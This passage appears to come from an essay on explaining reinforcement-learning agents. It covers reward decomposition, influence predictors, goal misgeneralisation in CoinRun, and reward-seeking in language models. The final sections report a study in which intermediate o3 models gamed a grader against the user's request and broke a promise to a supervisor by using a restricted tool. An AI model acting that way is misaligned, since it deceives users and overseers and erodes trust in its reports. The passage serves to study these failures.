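Averaging can make a dangerous route look safe if it is long. Suppose the stairs have an influence of 0.5 on 2 steps of a 10-step route and none on the others. Their average influence is 0.1. A 20-step route with 3 such steps averages only 0.075, so the system would describe it as less influenced by the stairs, although it has more steps near them.

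The equation causes a more serious problem. Because it takes a maximum, each predictor is trained as if the agent will head for that predictor's own source of reward, which is the assumption that made HRA's agent hit a wall in Cliffworld. The assumption makes even less sense for a penalty, which the agent is trying to avoid. If the delivery robot turns left, it never touches the stairs, so the correct stairs component is zero. But the predictor is trained as if the robot will turn back at once and step onto them. With γ = 0.99, it gives the stairs an influence of 0.1 × 0.99², or 0.098, for turning left, compared with 0.1 for going straight on.

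In their first experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for the predictors, although the agent's was 0.99. Influence then halves with every step away from a source, so the predictor mostly measures distance. An agent that never slips can walk past a staircase without losing anything, but the predictor would still output a strong influence for the staircase. The output would be high whether the agent learned to keep its distance because random moves during training sometimes led to penalties, or chose the other route because it was shorter.

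### Testing the claim of faithfulness

Alabdulkarim and colleagues say their technique achieves "a high degree of faithfulness", which they contrast with rationales such as the Frogger explainer's. They tested this in a grid world where an agent has to reach a green square without touching certain coloured shapes. For each action, they subtracted the negative influence from the positive influence. The action with the highest result matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. A classifier they trained to predict the agent's actions from the influence values was right 76% of the time. They don't report how often always guessing the agent's most common action would have been right.

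Agreement rose to 83% in states where an influence exceeded 0.1, and to more than 90% at higher thresholds. The researchers conclude that faithfulness is very high when decisions matter most. With a discount factor of 0.5, however, the states above the threshold are mainly those close to a reward. An influence of 1 for the move that touches a dangerous shape falls to 0.125 three moves earlier and to 0.06, below the threshold, four moves earlier. The states above 0.1 covered at least a fifth of the environment. If they covered exactly a fifth, agreement in the remaining states would be about 69%. A question about why the agent took a long detour may well concern one of these remaining states, because the agent often chooses between routes several moves before any danger.

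These scores are also for a rule that the explanations don't use. To explain a choice, the system averages influences over two simulated routes. The researchers did not test whether the source it names was the one that changed the agent's action. An engineer could test that by removing the stairs and running the agent again.

In their second experiment, they trained a Crafter agent mainly to find a diamond and gave it 15 influence predictors, for sources such as collecting wood or losing health. The combined predictors matched the agent's action 73% of the time. A classifier was right 70% of the time for movements in four directions and 61% of the time for all 11 actions, where a random guess would be right 9% of the time. Over nine runs, the predictors' combined value differed from the agent's own estimate of future reward by 3.13% on average.

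This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate comes from the agent's critic. The agent chooses its actions with a policy network, so even a perfect match would not show that the predictors describe how it chooses. The figure also measures only the error in the total. If the predictors gave too much credit to wood and equally too little to stone, the total would stay the same but the explanation would change. The diamond also dominates the total, because it earns 50 while no other achievement earns more than 1. Just before the agent reaches the diamond, a 3% error is about 1.5, more than any other achievement is worth.

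The researchers trained the Crafter predictors with the agent's own actor-critic algorithm and on the agent's own runs, which probably explains the close match. A critic of this type learns from the rewards that followed the agent's actions, not from the best possible result for one source. The Crafter predictors therefore seem to avoid the assumption in the published equation, and their values should add up to roughly the critic's total. They are a sounder record of expected reward than the grid-world predictors, but they still don't affect which action the agent chooses.

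Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe the explanations as post-hoc and the predictors as "outside the black box". Training the predictors at the same time as the agent gives them access to its experience, but does not make them part of its policy.

### What people learned from the explanations

Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 81 people to predict whether the grid-world agent would go up or down. Everyone's first prediction was wrong, because the researchers decided which shape was dangerous only after seeing each person's answer. Participants then saw either an explanation or just the agent's choice, and made two more predictions with the same shape dangerous.

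| What participants saw | First scored prediction right | Second scored prediction right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from influence predictors | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Average action value of each route | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Map coloured by the agent's values | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| No explanation | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

Only the difference from the group without an explanation was statistically significant. Each group had about 20 people, and the gap between 85.7% and 66.7% is four people. Participants rated the influence explanations as easier to understand than the numbers or the coloured map, but not as the most helpful for judging when to trust the agent.

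The influence explanations named the dangerous object, in phrases such as "the dangerous blue obstacles", while the other explanations gave only values. This advantage did not depend on the predictors, because an engineer could have copied the same fact from the reward code. The study therefore shows that knowing what the agent loses reward for helps people, but not that they need an influence predictor to find out.

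In the Crafter study, the researchers redrew the objects to stop its 96 participants from relying on common sense. Zombies became ducks, for example, and trees became rocks. After one explanation, 72% of the people who saw influences predicted the agent's next choice correctly, compared with 28% of those who saw its values and 34% of those who saw no explanation. This difference was significant. However, the correct answer was the option linked to the strongest influence, so the test partly measured whether people had absorbed what the predictors reported. One participant wrote that the descriptions explained "what Jade is doing, but not necessarily why". (Jade was the agent's name.)

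### What "I fear falling" adds

The system generates "I fear falling down the stairs" by comparing two averages, and the stairs predictor gives a higher number for one route than for the other. A plainer sentence would be "The route up passes closer to the stairs, where the agent loses reward." This contains everything the system calculated, and a user could still respond by blocking the stairs.

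The word "fear" implies that the agent would also avoid an open lift shaft, a loose railing or a steep ramp, as a person who fears falling would. Nobody has tested this, and an agent that learned from a penalty for stairs may ignore all of these. "Feels safer" has the same problem, because the predictors contain no estimate of safety beyond the listed penalties. First-person wording may also suggest that the agent is reporting its own state, when the sentence comes from a template and the numbers come from separate models.

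The sentence still has a better basis than a Frogger rationale. If an engineer retrained the agent without the stairs penalty, its stairs predictor would learn an influence of zero, and the system would have no basis for mentioning falling. The Frogger explainer would produce the same remark for the same move and board. Influence explanations therefore depend on the training reward, which is not the same as depending on the decision.

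### Predicting when each reward will arrive

Belief maps and influence predictors do not change the agent. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) change the agent so that the explanation consists of numbers it uses. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, splits an action's value by when the reward will arrive. For each action, the agent predicts the reward at each of the next N steps, plus a single figure for all later rewards. It adds these predictions and takes the action with the highest total.

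In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the predictions are:

| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The drone flies down because the coins arrive sooner, although both routes offer the same reward before discounting.

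The method would also distinguish the three delivery robots. The robot with the stairs penalty predicts −0.10 immediately and 0.86 after 15 steps. The robot that expects a crowd predicts 0.76 after 27 steps, and the robot that expects a locked door predicts 0.76 after 15. Reversing the discount turns that last figure into 0.88, the robot's estimated chance of making the delivery. If N were only 20, the crowd robot's delivery would be combined with any other later rewards in a single figure. The researchers can look further ahead without more outputs by grouping several steps together, but this makes the timing less precise. The split also doesn't identify the source of a reward, so the −0.10 could come from the stairs or from anything else that reduces the robot's reward at that moment.

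During training, the target for the immediate prediction is the reward just received. A reward two steps away now will be one step away after the next move, so the target for each later prediction is the next state's prediction for one step sooner, discounted. Every prediction assumes the same next action, the action whose predictions have the highest total, which avoids the error in HRA. Towers and colleagues found that they could not train the agent on the total alone, because the separate predictions then failed to settle on the correct values.

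The paper applies the method to agents that play Atari games. The *Space Invaders* agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, and the *Breakout* agent expected one about every 15. The *Seaquest* agent expected an early reward if it fired at once and a slightly later one if it waited, but its expectations differed little after that. These examples are easy to interpret, but the paper doesn't test whether the rewards arrived when the agents predicted them.

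### Can engineers add it to a trained agent?

Towers and colleagues note that nobody can recover the separate predictions from an ordinary action value, so an engineer who already has a trained agent has to train again to get them.

The researchers made this cheaper by using the trained agent as a teacher. A new agent, the student, first learned from a million steps of the teacher's stored experience, then played for itself. The training rewarded it for matching the teacher's choices as well as for predicting rewards. It ran about 10% more slowly than ordinary training. The students' scores were close to the teachers' or slightly higher:

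| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), suggests that the student can either replace the original agent or explain it. If the student replaces the original, its predictions are part of every choice it makes, whereas a student that only explains the original is a surrogate, and its explanations are post-hoc. The student's action values came close to the original's, but similar totals can come from different expected rewards. The reported scores and values also don't show how often the two agents would choose the same action.

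### How closely each method is tied to the decision

An engineer can find out whether a number is part of a decision by changing it and running the agent again. If she lowers the drone's predictions for the coins, the drone may fly up instead. If she changes a belief map or an influence predictor, the agent acts exactly as before. The methods can be ranked on this basis, with those that have no role in the choice ordered by how well they match the numbers that do:

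| Method | Relation to the agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Temporal reward decomposition, in an agent that chooses by action values | The agent adds up the numbers to choose |
| Belief map stored in a table | Not used, but gives the action values exactly when combined with the rewards |
| Belief map estimated by a network | Not used, and matches the action values only approximately |
| Influence predictors, as tested | Not used, and at best match the estimates of a critic that is not used either |

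Ordinary reward decomposition also belongs in the top row, on the same condition. The engineer could move a belief map there too by making the agent calculate its action values from the map and the rewards, but that would change the agent.

A method's place in this ranking does not determine how much people can learn from it. Towers asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had learned to pursue, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Answers were right 34.9% of the time with a language model's summaries of the agent's predicted rewards, and 53.0% of the time with videos of similar decisions from the agent's past, a post-hoc method that needs no retraining. The language model may have left out useful details. The agents also differed in what earned them reward, and a list of reward amounts and times does not identify the objects an agent is pursuing.

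## Does the training reward tell us why the trained agent acts?

Reward decomposition, belief maps and influence predictors all explain an agent's choices in terms taken from its reward. The delivery robot's explanations include a stairs component because its designers wrote a penalty for stairs. But the reward shapes the network only during training, and the trained network may respond to something that merely coincided with the reward.

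Suppose every staircase in the robot's building has a dark floor and a handrail. The reward code penalises stairs, but the critic might learn to predict a penalty wherever the floor is dark, and the policy might learn to turn away from handrails. Nobody could detect these differences in this building. An engineer who had read the reward code would say that the robot avoids stairs, but she would be wrong, because the robot would not turn away from a staircase without a handrail.

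### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people should not assume a trained agent aims for reward. He imagines someone training a robot to clear up rubbish, who presses a reward button whenever the robot puts something in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as a rule for grabbing rubbish in the middle of the camera's view. Later the robot learns that the button delivers the reward and that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to do so, because training has strengthened computations about rubbish and none about the button.

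Training favours agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not guarantee they will aim for reward, because training equally favours aiming for anything that always goes with it. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that heads for red objects earns just as much as one that heads for the goal. He adds that evolution selected organisms for spreading their genes but did not produce organisms that aim to do so.

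The argument applies to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. It doesn't cover an agent that keeps a table of values and repeatedly tries every action in every state. Convergence theorems guarantee that such an agent will find the policy that earns the most reward, wherever the reward comes from. Turner points out that agents in the real world can't explore this way, because trying everything would soon destroy them. He expected trained agents to have some weaker interest in reward. He had not yet analysed language models, which learn from text before they receive any reward.

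Even if Turner is right, the reward helps explain how an agent came to behave as it does. The robot may have learned to turn left because its designers penalised stairs, but it doesn't follow that the robot is detecting stairs when it turns.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to the end wall. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which were too varied for it to succeed by memorising a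 few routes.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because coins often lie on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from dying or getting stuck less often. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed slightly fewer coins than an agent that could not see them, so the coin may have had a small effect on the policy.

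They call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one that training rewarded. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, they compare two ways of accounting for the agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula adds up the probability of the path under every possible reward R, and the second does the same for every fixed rule of response d. The weights η are the prior probabilities of the rewards and rules. If the agent gets little reward but its path is more probable under the first formula than under the second, it counts as competently pursuing the wrong goal.

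The researchers tried the formulas in a small grid world. The scores are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a higher probability. A path to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as goal-directed behaviour and 30 as a fixed rule. A path that mostly wandered at random scored 72 and 69 respectively. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also infers a goal from behaviour, so it can't show that the network represents one.

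### The policy and the critic learned different things

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. In the CoinRun agent, the two shared the layers that process the picture and learned from the same games. Langosco and colleagues tested whether this led them to learn the same thing.

The critic evaluated 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, even though all the reward in training had come from coins.

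The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always stood. If the policy had learned the same goal, the agent would have stayed there or come back. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

| Part of the system | What it depended on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
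| Training reward | The coin | The coin earned 10 and nothing else earned anything |
| Critic | The end wall | Estimates were highest beside the wall, with or without a coin |
| Policy | Moving right | The agent ran past coins and through the wall |

Suppose a user asks why the agent jumped over a pit. An explanation based on the reward would be "It was trying to get the coin", and reward decomposition would add nothing because the reward has only one term. This explanation would look correct on every training level, since the agent did go to the coin. It fails when the coin is moved, because the agent doesn't turn back for the coin as it would if it were trying to get it.

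An explanation based on the critic, such as "It expects a reward at the end wall", would better fit the agent's behaviour on levels where the coin has moved. But it would wrongly predict that the agent stops at a passable wall. "It moves right" predicts the results of both experiments. Still, it only describes behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might also fit what they saw.

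### Goals that the reward never mentions

In CoinRun, an engineer could at least have guessed the truth by asking what else was near the coin. Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued keys, even though picking one up had never earned it a reward. It moved through mazes that contained keys and chests, and it earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent earned the most reward by collecting every key.

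When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. A list of reward components would include chests but not keys. An engineer could see the agent's expectations about keys only if she had thought to have it predict them separately, which the method of Lin and colleagues allows.

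The name of a component can also hide an ambiguity. In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. If the designers had labelled the component "line", the explanation would have named the wrong property.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that could observe its own reward and still did not act on it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing reward. From the reward code, we might infer that the agent was trying to visit the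 spheres in the correct order, but "follow the partner" fits its behaviour much better. Turner's argument would also lead us to expect this, because following had always coincided with reward in training.

### When the named values do enter the choice

This objection applies less to an agent that chooses by adding up component values, because it has no separate policy that could learn something different. But its estimates can still depend on something other than what was rewarded. The CoinRun critic learned only from coin rewards, yet its estimates depended on the end wall. If an agent chose its moves by similar estimates, its chart might show a high value for "coin" as it ran towards the wall and away from the coin. The chart would correctly show the number behind the choice, but a reader could conclude only that the agent's estimate of coin reward was high in that direction, not that the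 agent was heading for the coin.

An engineer can find out what an estimate depends on by changing the state, as FAX does with the Crafter agents. If she removes the coin and the coin value hardly changes, the value depends on something else. But it is hard to know what to change. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin always stood beside the end wall because they had put it there. An engineer using an ordinary training environment may not know which features have always occurred together.

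### How varied training narrows the gap

If an agent pursues the wrong thing because two features always occurred together in training, separating them should help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, this failure became much less common. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

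Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a game where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields give no reward but protect it from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters nearby, so it learned to collect shields. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Someone reading the reward code might think it collected shields to avoid monsters, though none were left. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced the later, safe part of the game and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

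*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may not teach an agent the true goal when few levels distinguish it from a proxy. A proxy is a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels distinguishes the two goals. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training finds a policy whose average score is within some small ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε, training may settle on the policy that follows the proxy.

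Their remedy is to concentrate training on levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. A second program, the adversary, chooses levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If a mouse goes to the corner whatever happens, the adversary will choose mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

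In the simplest version of the theory, the policy receives the identity of its level as input, so a single policy could be optimal on every level and have zero regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels. So it can't lose much by following a proxy, however common the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal become after training.

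The researchers tested this in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents followed the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two games and about 1% in the third. Regret-based methods usually prevented this with smaller shares. The most advanced one, which could calculate the best possible score on each level, produced agents that pursued the true goal at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

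But in a game with keys and chests, a version of the method that estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary training. The agent had rarely scored well on the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

These methods work only in environments where someone can generate the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. The theorem also covers only the agent's scores. If a mouse has low regret wherever the cheese is, we can reliably predict that it will go to the cheese, but the theorem doesn't show how the network finds it. The network could still be detecting another feature that accompanies the cheese on every possible level.

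Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without rewarding the agent in the new levels, where the coin had moved. Their method compared unlabelled images from those levels with the original training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by picking one of two pictures, and the agent then trained on the chosen reward. It collected 71.70% of the coins, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued both candidates without asking a person. The method is proprietary and was tested on only one game, but it illustrates the problem well. The original rewards fitted both candidates equally, so choosing between them required other information.

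### What reward components explain about one answer

Game designers usually write the reward as code, but a language model's reward often comes from another model. This can be a reward model, which is a network trained on people's preferences to score answers. Some reward models score qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness separately. In other cases a grader, usually a language model, awards points for the items on a written rubric. Developers could publish these component scores, but it is unclear what they would explain.

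Suppose a user asks how to treat a headache. The rubric gives 3 points for advising a doctor's visit if the pain persists, 2 for stating a safe dose and 1 for brevity. During training, the model writes four answers to the question:

| Answer | Doctor | Dose | Brevity | Total | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | +1.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | +0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 |
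| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |

Many training methods compare each answer's total score with the average for the same question, and make better answers more likely and worse ones less likely. The advice about a doctor adds the most to every total, but all four answers include it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The scores therefore explain answer A's grade, but the largest one played no part in reinforcing that answer. The advice may have mattered a great deal earlier in training, when some answers lacked it.

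After training, the model normally writes its answers without using the grader. An engineer can still score a new answer and report 3 points for the advice, but this is a particularly indirect post-hoc explanation. It shows what a grader would have rewarded in the answer. The model might have given the advice because training rewarded it, because medical websites usually include it, or because the user mentioned a worrying symptom.

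An engineer could measure the criterion's influence by training a second model without it. Suppose 90% of the original model's answers recommend a doctor, but only 40% of the second model's do. If the criterion only added this advice to answers and never removed it, it accounts for 50 of every 90 answers that recommend a doctor. The engineer would have good evidence about the model's general tendency, but she still couldn't tell whether a particular answer was one of the 50.

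Component scores do enter the decision in one common arrangement, where the system writes several answers, scores them all, and shows the user the one with the highest score. Just as component values explain why the delivery robot turned left, these scores explain why the system chose answer A over answer B, but not why the model wrote answer A. The scores' labels also need checking, because a network that produces a "helpfulness" score may have learned to respond partly to length.

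The same high score can also come from models with very different aims. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several theories of what will motivate AI systems, including reward itself, a collection of habits, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Reinforcement learning would favour the behaviour that each of these motivations produces, so we could not tell from even a complete record of the reward which one a model had acquired.

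### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model trains on text about reward, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about a grader can occur early in reinforcement learning and earn reward. This matters for Turner's argument because, if training strengthens that reasoning, the reward may become part of the model's reason for acting.

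In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4.

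One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Examples like this suggest reward-seeking, but models do not always write down their reasons, and they may recognise that they are being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* therefore defines reward-seeking by an experiment, as the extent to which changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what the model does.

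To change those beliefs, the researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. They began with harmless matters of programming style, such as two ways of building a list. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred style f while users preferred the alternative. Another copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f)

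The method has to set the grader against another party, because a model that learns only that the grader likes f might infer that users like it too, and write f for their sake. The researchers tried the simpler method, which lacks this contrast, on models they had trained to please a known party, and it failed to identify that party. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must support the law. On short programming tasks, the contrastive method identified the right party for all three models they tested.

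In the o3 run, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on, averaged over 14 programming tests, while gaps between other parties changed little. Højmark and colleagues then tried a more serious conflict. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not complete its task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table gives how often the model broke its promise:

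| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two late copies had the same reward history until they read different documents. The original reward therefore can't explain why one usually broke its promise and the other usually kept it, but their beliefs about the grader can. Publishing the real rubric would help explain such a model's answer only if the model's beliefs about the rubric were correct.

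Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The promise experiment doesn't quite test this, because the model could obtain the reward by completing the task. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. But their results do show that some language models' choices can depend heavily on what they think will earn reward, so Turner's example of the rubbish robot is a poor guide to those models.

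In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result. Even for o3, the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the experiments mostly concerned programming.

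### When training favours seeking reward

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want developers to be able to find and address the pressures that spread unwanted traits. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that one such pressure is more varied training, which would make reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

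A simplified example shows why that might happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts during training. If all of them are in one environment, training can reinforce 10,000 times a habit that suits that environment. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each specialised habit only 100 times, while reasoning about what the grader will reward could help in all 10,000 attempts. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more than any skill specific to one task.

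*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for that reasoning to dominate by the end. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is almost a straight line. These results come from the toy model and were not measured in real training.

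Variety may therefore have opposite effects in the two cases. Varied levels helped the CoinRun agent because moving right fails on some of them. Trying to satisfy the grader need not fail in any training environment, because the grader decides what counts as success. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues argue that adding environments may not remove reward-seeking. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score may give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward.

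Evidence from inside the network may help distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues cite work on Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic's researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and found that it represents environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward. When the researchers altered that activity to suppress the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.
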